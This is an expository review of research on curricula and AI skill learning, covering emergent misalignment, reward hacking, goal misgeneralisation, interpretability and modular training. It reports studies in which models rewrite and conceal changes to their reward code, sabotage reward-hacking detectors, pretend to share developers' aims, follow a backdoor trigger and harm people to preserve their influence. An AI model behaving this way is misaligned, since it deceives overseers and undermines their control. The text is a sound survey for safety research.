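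One explanation is that the model learns what sort of author would write such code. Suppose it can imitate many authors, of whom one in a thousand is malicious. If a malicious author hides a flaw in 50 per cent of their programs and an ordinary author leaves a flaw in 5 per cent, each flawed program multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by ten. After three flawed programs the odds are about even, and after five they are about 100 to 1. If the user asks for a flawed program, both kinds of author supply one, so the odds stay the same. Fine-tuning doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but researchers at OpenAI have found internal features that correspond to such characters and affect how far the misbehaviour spreads.

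Researchers later found the effect in other families of models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports had the same effect as flawed code. A very small change to a model can be enough. In one experiment, researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained only a rank-1 adapter, the smallest version of a common add-on. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, such an adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers, while the grid has nearly 17 million. Affected models may still refuse openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals could miss the change.

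Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote flawed code only when a particular phrase was present. It gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the phrase appeared, but seemed normal without it. Teachers who didn't know the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

The side effects are partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules for the same narrow lesson, but among models that learned it equally well, none behaved clearly better elsewhere. Penalising changes to the model's other behaviour seems more promising. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites work that used a penalty based on KL divergence to find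 versions of the lesson without the broad effect.

### From small cheats to larger ones

Betley and colleagues supplied the bad examples. In RL, a system can discover bad behavior on its own, and a graded series of tasks may lead it from one kind to the next. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by building a curriculum of tasks in which a language model could earn reward dishonestly. In the earliest tasks, it only had to flatter the user, and in later ones it could misreport its own work. The final task, which they never used for training, gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward.

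Training on the earlier tasks made cheating on later ones more common. After the full curriculum, the model rewrote its own reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts at the final task, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model that hadn't gone through the curriculum never rewrote its reward in 100,000 attempts. The trained model's rate of about 0.14 per cent would have produced about 137 cases in that many attempts.

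Training the model to stop flattering users made the worst behaviour rarer but did not eliminate it. This matters for the idea that teachers can correct a skill before other skills depend on it, because by the time the flattery was corrected, some of the behaviour that had developed from it could continue without it.

The rate was low, and the researchers had designed every task to be easy to exploit. In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a more realistic experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues). The team told a pretrained model about some ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its training documents or in its prompt. They then trained the model with RL on exploitable tasks from Anthropic's own training. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways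 nobody had rewarded. It co-operated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code about 12 per cent of the time.

Ordinary safety training on conversations improved the model's behaviour in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained in tasks where it acted as an agent. Three countermeasures worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. With this prompting, the model still cheated almost every time, but broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As with the class on computer security, permission seems to change what the behaviour implies.

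In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the main result with an openly available Llama model with 70 billion weights. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which correct programs would often fail, and gave it hints about how to cheat. They scored misbehaviour on ten measures, using conversations run by an automated auditor and two scenarios in which the model could harm someone to protect or extend its own influence. Scores rose in runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never did. Models trained on repaired tasks did not learn to cheat and showed less misbehaviour. With an inoculation prompt, the model learned to cheat, but its score stayed close to that of models that hadn't.

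Inoculation doesn't always work. Jose and Stastny report that a team at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. *Countdown-Code* (2026) had better results with two smaller models, which cheated almost every time when their training prompt encouraged it and almost never once that prompt was removed. However, the model still learns to cheat, and the method relies on the prompt's wording to confine the cheating to training. When teachers can find the flaw in the task that allows cheating, fixing it is safer.

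If developers can't find every flaw, they might still influence which bad habit the model learns. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposes this in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*. Developers would prepare the model so that cheating, if it spread, would turn into a fairly harmless wish for reward rather than something like a wish for lasting power. A spillway is a channel that carries excess water safely past a dam.

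### The right skill and the wrong goal

A system can learn the skill its teachers wanted and still use it for the wrong goal. In a standard example, an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin, always at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. This is called goal misgeneralisation. A system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, after training in which the right and wrong goals led to the same behaviour. Mikolov and colleagues' imagined Teacher had to guard against a similar confusion when it varied the search for an apple.

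*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how the mix of training tasks affects which goal an agent learns. In one task, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and in most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner. A mouse that wants the cheese and one that wants to reach the corner behave alike in those mazes, so only mazes with the cheese somewhere else distinguish the two goals.

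If such mazes are rare, ordinary training may not correct the mistake. Suppose each maze is worth at most 1 point and such mazes make up a share α of the training set. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most α points per maze on average. In practice, training stops once the agent's average score is within some margin ε of the best possible, and the corner-seeking mouse meets that standard if α is no greater than ε. For example, if α is 0.01 and ε is 0.02, training could end with a mouse that ignores the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90 per cent of the mazes it meets later, the mouse could fail in nearly all of those mazes.

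The proposed remedy is to choose tasks by regret, the best possible score in a task minus the agent's score. A second program, the adversary, looks for mazes where the mouse's regret is high. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary selects more of those mazes until the mouse changes its behaviour.

In theory, this gives a strong guarantee. The agent can see which maze it is in, so some policy is optimal in every maze, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum therefore scores at most ε points below the best possible score in any maze the adversary could have chosen, however often that kind of maze comes up in use. The guarantee doesn't cover other mazes.

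Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three simulated worlds. With randomly selected mazes, agents in two worlds learned the wrong goal unless about 10 per cent of the mazes distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. Regret-based selection usually worked with a smaller share. The strongest version, which could calculate the best possible score exactly, worked in all three worlds even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

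The world most like a curriculum of small skills was the hardest for this method. The mouse had to collect keys and use them to open chests, but earned points only for the chests. Most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense. The test mazes had ten keys and three chests, and a mouse that had learned to treat keys as the goal wasted time on keys it didn't need. Any intermediate skill could cause this problem, because practising it is nearly always worthwhile during training.

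In this world, one regret-based method did worse than random selection. It couldn't calculate the best possible score, so it used the best score the agent had achieved so far. Agents rarely did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so this estimate was too low there, and the method underestimated how much they still had to learn. Regret-based selection also needs a reward that is correct in unusual cases and a way to find or create those cases. When no training maze distinguished the goals, it worked only if the program could edit mazes into ones that did.

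These results suggest a risk in starting with easy lessons. Teachers often make a task easier by removing variation, such as by always putting the cheese in the same place, and this can remove the cases that show what the goal is. Those cases don't necessarily have to be included from the start, since people in Rubruck and colleagues' bug-sorting experiment did best when the exceptions came mainly at the end. But the exceptions do have to come up often enough that ignoring them hurts the learner's performance.

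### Learning to please the grader

More varied tasks can rule out goals such as reaching a corner or running to the right, but not the goal of earning the reward, because that goal fits every rewarded task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking if it represents its grader, which may be a person or a program, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the note and answered 4.

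A reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that users, for example, prefer the opposite style. The other read the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the first style:

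grader gap = rate when the grader likes it − rate when the users like it

If the first copy uses the style 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows neither preference has a gap of about zero, and one that follows the users' preference has a negative gap. Comparing two copies also helps rule out the simpler explanation that reading about a coding style makes a model use it more.

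Højmark and colleagues applied this test to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow during training, but it stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers. The later copies' honesty also depended more on what they believed the grader wanted. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found it needed the tool to finish the job. Whether the late copy kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had read that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing the task.

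To check the method, the team measured a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned the habit less thoroughly. The method therefore seems to measure something real, but the rise during ordinary RL may not happen in all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the rise with published versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RL, and found no such effect.

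Models may differ partly because some receive more varied training than others. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

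Varied training favors general strategies because it gives each narrow trick fewer chances to earn a reward. Suppose training consists of 1,000 attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can be rewarded up to 1,000 times, as often as a general strategy. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick has only ten chances, while a general strategy still has 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can take over even if the system is very unlikely to think about reward at first, though a lower starting chance means the training has to be more varied.

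This creates a difficulty for a curriculum of thousands of small skills, each with its own test. The variety would discourage narrow tricks and make it easier to distinguish the intended goal from most of its rivals, but reward-seeking would work on all of the tests. Regret-based selection wouldn't help, because it measures regret with the same reward, so a successful reward-seeker would have zero regret. Reading instructions carefully and checking one's work also help across many tasks, and teachers would want those habits to spread.

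### Can earlier lessons protect against later ones?

If bad habits can spread from narrow lessons, good ones might as well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small share of conversations to an otherwise ordinary RL mixture. These conversations rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and admitting uncertainty, in situations that made them difficult. The model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of behaviour than one trained from the same starting point with the same computing power. The tests covered deception, reward hacking and harmful advice, among other things.

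The traits also carried over between subjects. When the special conversations were only about health, the model improved on tests of honesty and reward hacking in other areas. When the conversations left out health and science, the model still improved on health. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with one open model but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training conversations weren't good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

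Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned their model on bad medical advice. It got somewhat worse on health, but its behaviour in other areas worsened far less than a comparison model's. We would want early training to have this lasting effect, but the comparison model had no RL training, so ordinary RL may explain part of the difference. Better scores on tests of good behaviour also don't by themselves show that a model has better aims. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeking model may do well on these tests because it recognises what they reward.

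Jose and Stastny tried a different early lesson, which backfired. Before RL, they trained their model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They hoped this would work like an inoculation prompt without requiring changes to the later training. The model passed every test of whether it had learned the lesson. It spoke well of reward hacking, kept to this view when challenged and approved of its own cheating.

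After RL, however, it misbehaved more than models that had not been given the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, while the five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 126 chance that the four highest scores all came from the runs with the documents.

They think the lesson failed because it had to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had learned in pretraining. A lesson that created a new link did work. After reading documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a model that then learned to cheat started to reason that way more often. Both experiments used one model, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might have overridden the old link.

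Passing a test at the end of a lesson therefore doesn't show how the lesson will affect later ones. Teachers could find out by first giving the next lesson to a copy of the system and testing the copy on unrelated matters. Jose and Stastny's RL took only 24 training steps, so a rehearsal would have taken little compute. For one of the long training runs that produce leading models, a full rehearsal would use as much compute as the run itself, and a shorter one might end before the unwanted habit appeared.

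## Can taught skills be found inside a neural network?

Testing a system before and after each lesson can reveal a problem, but it doesn't show which part of the network to change. Skills can share weights, so to correct one skill without disturbing the others, teachers first need to find a part that handles that skill and little else.

### How to tell where a skill is

A component of a network can be a single unit, a group of units or a whole layer. If a component becomes active whenever the robot unlocks a door, it might hold the skill, or it might only respond to the sight of a door. Researchers test this with ablation, which means disabling the component, often by fixing its output at its average value, and seeing what the network can no longer do. If the component holds the unlocking skill, the robot should stop unlocking doors but still be able to stack parcels. Checking other skills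 matters because disabling the robot's camera would also stop it unlocking doors, along with nearly everything else it does.

Researchers can also disable everything except the component to see whether the skill survives. In another test, called activation patching, they run the network on two inputs that need different answers and copy one component's activity from the first run into the second. If the second answer changes to match the first, the component carries information that determines the answer.

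### Skills that share units

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied how to build systems with only a narrow set of skills, such as a coding assistant without the broad general knowledge of today's models. They used a larger version of the panel of switches, with 64 ordinary switches and four selectors, each linked to its own group of four switches. When one selector is on, the network must determine whether an odd number of switches in that group are down. When all four are on, it must do the same for all 16 switches. A network that can work out the answer for each group can combine those answers to get the answer for all 16. For example, if the groups have one, two, three and four switches down, two of the groups are odd, so the total is even.

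Twenty-seven of 40 networks learned the composed task when trained on a mixture of it and the four simple tasks, but none of another 40 did when trained on the composed task alone. Each network had up to 2 billion examples, and only a fifth of those in the mixture were composed, so the networks trained only on the composed task had far more practice at it. There are 635,376 ways to choose four switches from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, so the simple tasks make the search much smaller.

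Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text. But when a narrow skill does depend on others, developers who want only that skill may have to teach several others first and remove them afterwards.

To test removal, they trained networks on two separate families of skills. Each family had three simple tasks and one that combined them. They then tried to keep the first family's composed skill and remove the second's by pruning, which means deleting units permanently. They gave each unit a score:

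score = |average error with the unit − average error without it|

They scored each unit by how much the error on the skill they wanted to keep rose without it, and deleted the units with the lowest scores first. If the error rises from 0.02 to 0.03 without one unit and to 0.30 without another, the first unit is deleted before the second.

Pruning quickly damaged the skill it was meant to keep, but another 1,000 training steps often restored it. A network can't learn the composed task from scratch in 1,000 steps, so some of the machinery for it must have survived. Retraining also showed that the unwanted skill had often partly survived, even after as much pruning as possible without permanently losing the wanted skill. The two skills shared units, although they had no switches in common.

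How much the skills shared depended heavily on the network's random starting weights. In some networks, pruning removed the unwanted skill completely. So someone who knows exactly what a network was taught still doesn't know whether it keeps two skills separate.

Michaud and colleagues got a cleaner separation by training the networks further on the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty called group lasso:

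penalty = λ Σ √(sum of the squares of one unit's weights)

The sum runs over all the units, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A unit with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5λ. The pull towards zero doesn't weaken as a unit's weights shrink, so the weights of units that contribute nothing to the skill tend to reach zero. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could delete more units without losing the wanted skill, and they couldn't recover the unwanted one.

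They found less structure in a Llama language model with about a billion weights. To preserve its ability to predict Python code, they deleted the units they scored as least important for that task, then retrained the model. Deleting random units worked just as well after a moderate amount of retraining, so the scores didn't identify a distinct "Python" part of the model. They note that their pruning method was simple and that a better one might find one. They also didn't test whether the pruned model had lost its other abilities.

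### When the order of lessons changes the result

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) varied when each skill was taught, which none of those experiments did. It trained small language models on two conflicting tasks, copying the first symbol of a string and copying the last. In each example, the model saw four strings with answers that all followed one of these rules, and had to apply the same rule to a fifth string. Some models practised both tasks equally throughout. Others began with 90 per cent copy-last examples, and that share fell steadily to 50 per cent.

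All 100 models with the uneven start learned both tasks, but only 22 of the 100 with the even mixture did. Bruijns and colleagues then disabled the attention part of the second layer, which brings together information from different places in the text:

| Training | Copy-first accuracy after ablation | Copy-last accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven start | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| Even mixture | 51.9% | 42.9% |

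A model that could no longer tell the tasks apart and always copied the last symbol would get about the same scores as those in the first row, so that row is weak evidence of a cleanly separated skill. Activation patching gives better evidence. In the models with the uneven start, copy-first depended mainly on attention in the second layer, while copy-last depended mainly on that layer's feed-forward network. In the other models, both tasks depended on attention alone.

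The separation made correction easier. When Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned the models to refuse one of the tasks, models with the uneven start kept doing the other task, while models trained on the even mixture often refused both, especially early in fine-tuning.

This is the best evidence so far that a curriculum can make skills easier to correct separately, but it comes from very small models, and neither task was a step towards the other. When one skill builds on another, a network may do better if they share components. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small model to add numbers given either directly, as in 17 + 19, or through variables, as in b + 19 after b = 17. Totals wrapped round at 59, like hours on a clock. The model used the same component for both kinds of sum. When they isolated the adding part and tested it on every pair of numbers, it was right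 99.94 per cent of the time.

### How lessons change the method

A curriculum can also change how a network solves a problem. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained models to calculate b raised to the power aˣ and give the remainder after division by 59. If a = 2, b = 6 and x = 2, then aˣ = 4, 6⁴ = 1,296, and the remainder is 57. The prompts didn't state a or b, so the models had to infer them from examples. Some models trained on prompts that gave examples using a alone, then b alone, then both. Others trained on the same kinds of example, but with only one kind in each prompt.

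Lee and colleagues then used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular value from a network's internal activity. The probes could read the intermediate result during the composed task in models taught with the step-by-step prompts, but mostly couldn't in the other models. A probe can read a value that the network never uses, so this evidence is only correlational. But models trained on step-by-step prompts with few composed examples failed when the early examples used different values of a and b from the composed ones, which suggests that they did rely on the parts.

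The mix of examples affected how much the models relied on the parts. With ten examples of each part and four composed examples, they relied mainly on the parts. With four of each part and 16 composed examples, they seemed to use the parts for the first composed question and then learn partly from the composed examples. An inspector therefore could not assume that every model taught the parts would use them throughout.

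*Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals* (Hocker, Constantinople and Savin, 2024) compared neural networks with rats. Each trial signalled the size of a reward but not when it would arrive, and the rat or network could give up waiting and start a new trial. Rewards were larger in some periods than in others, and the rats waited longer for a medium-sized reward when the other rewards were small. Networks did the same only if they had first learned four simple skills in a "kindergarten": remembering a value, counting time, combining information over time and inferring which period they were in. Training first on simple but irrelevant tasks didn't have this effect.

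Hocker and colleagues found that networks trained with the kindergarten had more features such as attractors, which are patterns that internal activity tends to settle into, than networks trained with only the usual animal-training steps. One part of the network also represented good and bad periods clearly, which didn't happen with simpler curricula. Someone inspecting the network would therefore have more to examine, but could connect some of it more easily with a taught skill.

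Teaching the wrong part of a task can leave a learner with a poor strategy that is hard to unlearn. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics in the medial entorhinal cortex* reports this in animals and networks trained on only one part of a memory task.

### Giving each skill its own place

Developers can decide in advance where a network should learn something. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some of those changes, so that chosen examples mainly update a chosen region. The whole network still helps to produce each answer. They used this to remove an ability from a language model in three steps:

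1. They add new units to some of the layers.
2. They train the model from scratch. When it reads text related to the ability, they reduce or even reverse the updates to the original units in those layers, so that the new units do most of the learning.
3. They delete the new units and briefly train the model on other text to repair any damage.

The two-weight network that forgot skill A shows why this can work. With both weights at 1, it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). Suppose developers add a third weight, v, which also multiplies the first input, and train only v on skill B. Training raises v to 2, so the network correctly outputs 3 for (1, 0). Deleting v removes B and leaves A intact. But while v is active, the network outputs 4 instead of 2 for A's input, so developers also have to train the parts to work together or switch v off when the network uses A.

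Cloud and colleagues tested the method on children's stories, with those that mentioned forests or trees as the material to remove. When they labelled only some of these stories, deleting the new units worked better than leaving the labelled stories out of training. The likely reason, which they call absorption, is that once the new units have learned from the labelled stories, they also help to predict the unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. But the method made the network perform worse on other stories, and the drop grew as they routed more text.

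The separation was far from clean in a larger model with 0.7 billion weights. Researchers routed 20 virology-related words to a small region and then deleted it. The model's prediction error rose by 1.69 on virology text but by 1.94 on general text, so the region was used for much more than virology. After brief retraining on general text and some retraining on two virology examples, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text but only 0.03 above it on general text.

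*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a method called GRAM. Each layer has a large core and several small modules, one for each restricted subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns, while the shared weights learn only some of the time. When it trains on ordinary text, the core learns, and the program sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with it. Developers can later switch off any module to remove that subject from the model.

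Roland and colleagues score a model's remaining ability by how much ordinary training would give the same prediction error. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts as well as an ordinary one 60 per cent of the way through training. In a test with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general stories and 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, but only 0.61 on one topic it was meant to lose. A model never trained on that topic scored 0.65, because general knowledge of language is enough to predict much of any story.

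In a model with 800 million weights, GRAM separated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It did about as well as training five models on different selections of text, with a fifth of the computation, and added at most 10 per cent to the active weights in the feed-forward networks. The results held up reasonably well in models of up to 5 billion weights. But Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, and they don't know whether the separation would remain after fine-tuning or RL.

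They also tried a method closer to a curriculum, in which they trained a model on general text, froze it, and then trained a separate small add-on for each restricted subject. This worked about as well as GRAM with one add-on at a time, but performance fell when they used several together. GRAM's modules could all be active without this loss. Someone teaching skills this way could therefore keep them separate fairly easily, but might struggle to combine them.

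### Removing most of the connections

Separate modules show developers where a skill is, but not how it works. To make the workings readable, researchers at OpenAI trained language models with very few connections (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero. They gradually kept fewer, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

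They then took 20 simple coding tasks and searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Disabling everything outside a circuit left the skill intact, while disabling only the circuit badly damaged it. For example, one model used a circuit with just nine connections to close quoted text. The circuit detected the opening quotation mark, recorded whether it was single or double, and later copied the matching mark.

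In another task, the model had to decide whether a list was inside another list, so that it could close the right number of brackets. Gao and colleagues found that it estimated this by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Looking inside the network let the researchers foresee a mistake they might not have thought to test for, and this didn't require a planned curriculum.

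These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce leading models. They closely studied three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. At that rate, 1,000 skills would take one person more than four working years. Later work suggests that parts of these models could be understood in more detail. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights each have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models.

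### Watching a skill form

Checkpoints saved during training can show whether a network learned a skill in the way its teachers intended. Exoo and colleagues found that their model first learned to add plain numbers, then to look up variables, and finally to handle difficult arrangements it hadn't been trained on. This order fits the structure they found in the finished model, where variables feed into the adding component.

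In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the order in which models learned the tasks showed that they used different methods. Models given few composed examples per prompt learned the composed task only after its parts. Those given many could solve it before they had learned the parts, once they had seen enough examples, and probes at that stage found little sign of the intermediate results. A network that masters a whole task before one of its parts is probably not using that part as its teachers planned.

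A component can also lose its role as training continues. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) looked for matching features in a Pythia language model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. One feature detected the word ending "-ists", as in "pharmacists". It had similar influence at the first two checkpoints but much less at the third. A record of which components a skill uses at an early checkpoint may therefore be out of date by the end of training, even if the model still has the skill.

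Researchers who train a model on a gradual curriculum could save a copy of it before and after each lesson, then use activation patching to find which components the new skill depends on. They would have an advantage over people inspecting an ordinary model, because they would know when the model learned the skill and which intermediate results to look for. Comparing internal activity between tasks, as Liu and colleagues did, could suggest which skills are related, but not which components they share.

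### Reuse makes separation harder

A gradual curriculum is meant to produce skills that build on one another, which limits how separate they can be. If ten skills use the same adding component, correcting a fault in that component could improve all ten, but removing the component would probably damage all ten. Roland and colleagues raise the same problem with dangerous knowledge, since much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine is also useful for making a biological weapon.

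Stepwise teaching is most likely to help inspection when researchers start with an untrained network, teach it a few known skills at different times, and save checkpoints from each lesson. The experiments by Michaud and colleagues suggest that lessons alone don't reliably keep skills separate, so people who must be able to remove a particular skill would need something like gradient routing. A curriculum could make gradient routing easier to use, because the teacher already knows which skill each example is meant to teach.

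Confining a skill to one part of a network has to start early in training. Cloud et al. and Roland et al. either controlled from the beginning where their models learned restricted subjects or kept those subjects out until they could add them separately. A developer who starts with an ordinary pretrained model can put a new lesson in its own module, but the model may already have learned much of that skill elsewhere. Switching off the module would then leave the earlier version in place.

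## Are skills easier to control as separate units?

Skills are hard to keep apart inside one network, so some designers give each skill its own module, program or page of instructions. People can then test, replace or delete a skill, and they can also read it if it consists of code or words. But something still has to select which skill to use, and checking the skills is much less useful if nobody can check that selection.

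### Skills with a start and a stop

Reinforcement learning has had a standard description of a separate skill since 1999, when Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh published the options framework. An option has three parts:

- The start condition is the set of situations in which the system may begin the skill.
- The policy determines what the system does while it is using the skill.
- The stop condition gives the chance, in each situation, that the skill ends there.

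A robot's door-opening option might start only in front of a closed door, turn the handle and push, and stop once the door is open. A badly chosen stop condition can be dangerous. If the door is jammed, this robot will keep pushing until someone intervenes, so its designers should add a time limit.

A second policy chooses between the options. It values option o in situation s by the rewards along the way and the value of the place where the option ends:

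Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

Here E is the expected value, k is the number of steps the option takes, r₁ to rₖ are the rewards for those steps, γ is the discount, and V(s′) is the value of the final situation. Suppose a hospital robot can reach the pharmacy, worth 10 points, in three steps through a crowded ward or in ten steps along a service corridor. With a discount of 0.99 and no other rewards, the ward route is worth 9.70 points and the corridor route 9.04, so the robot goes through the ward, and testing each route separately would not have changed this choice.

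The designers can easily fix this by using the start condition to forbid the ward option during visiting hours. The limit is firm as long as the robot can choose only multi-step options. But the framework also counts any single action as a one-step option, and designers often include these so that the robot can still find the best behaviour. The robot could then cross the ward one step at a time, much like the warehouse robot with its single moves.

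### Machine teaching

Engineers use a similar structure in machine teaching, a way of training industrial controllers. They ask experienced operators how they divide up a job, then train a module for each part and add a selector that switches between the modules. Tech Briefs' *Why Human Expertise Is Driving the Future of Autonomy* describes a glass plant where an operator laid out seven control strategies, and each became a module.

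O'Reilly's *Building Blocks for Machine Teaching* describes teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. The usual reward gives points for moving forward and subtracts 100 for a fall. Robots trained on it tend to adopt safer movements, such as kneeling on one leg and dragging themselves along with the other. In the chapter, the robot instead learned three skills, lifting a leg, planting it and swinging the opposite leg, and a fourth that switched between them. Each of the three had its own goal and allowed the hips and knees to move only within certain ranges. The robot still made many mistakes and had to learn to balance on its own, but it spent no time on movements that didn't resemble walking.

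This robot is more predictable because of the limits on its joints, which rule out some movements however the learning goes. In another project from the same chapter, engineers trained a cooling system for seven Microsoft buildings with one module for each of four temperature ranges, so anyone who knows the temperature knows which module should be running. Modules can still interact badly at the boundaries between ranges. If one module runs the pumps hard above 25 degrees and another slows them below 25, a temperature close to 25 could make the system switch back and forth every minute, even though both modules passed their tests.

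Few measurements have been published, and they concern learning speed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks* (2017), Gudimella, Story and colleagues at the machine-teaching company Bonsai split a robot manipulation task into reusable modules. Their system needed 45 times fewer interactions with its environment than the best earlier method. This is strong evidence that dividing up a task can speed up learning, but the researchers did not test whether it also helps operators predict what the robot will do.

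### Skills as programs and documents

Language-model agents can store skills as text. An influential early example was Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang, Yuqi Xie and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a short program for each task, such as making a pickaxe, and revised it until it completed the task. Voyager then saved the program with a description. For a new task, it retrieved the programs whose descriptions best matched, and GPT-4 could use them as parts of a new program. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents and reached some milestones up to 15.3 times faster.

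Voyager learned new skills without changing GPT-4's weights, so learning a new skill couldn't damage an old one. A person could also read every program saved in its library. But GPT-4 wrote new code for each new task, so the library did not limit what Voyager could do.

Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025 and made them an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder with a file of ordinary written instructions and, if needed, other documents and programs. The model starts with only the name and description of each installed skill. It reads the full instructions if it judges the skill relevant, and opens the other files only when it needs them. One skill for filling in PDF forms includes a program that lists the fields in a form. The program works the same way every time, but the model decides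 whether to run it.

An Agent Skill is therefore more like a manual than a skill in the usual sense, and the ability to follow it is in the model. Willison, in *Agent Skills*, calls the standard's specification tiny and heavily under-specified, so different agents may handle the same folder differently.

### Human-written skills, self-written skills and none

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured how much these manuals help. They collected 87 realistic tasks in areas such as finance, natural science and software engineering, each with a program that checks the result. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) three times on every task, with and without human-written skills. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

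For three combinations, they also had the model write its own skills before a fresh copy attempted the task:

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

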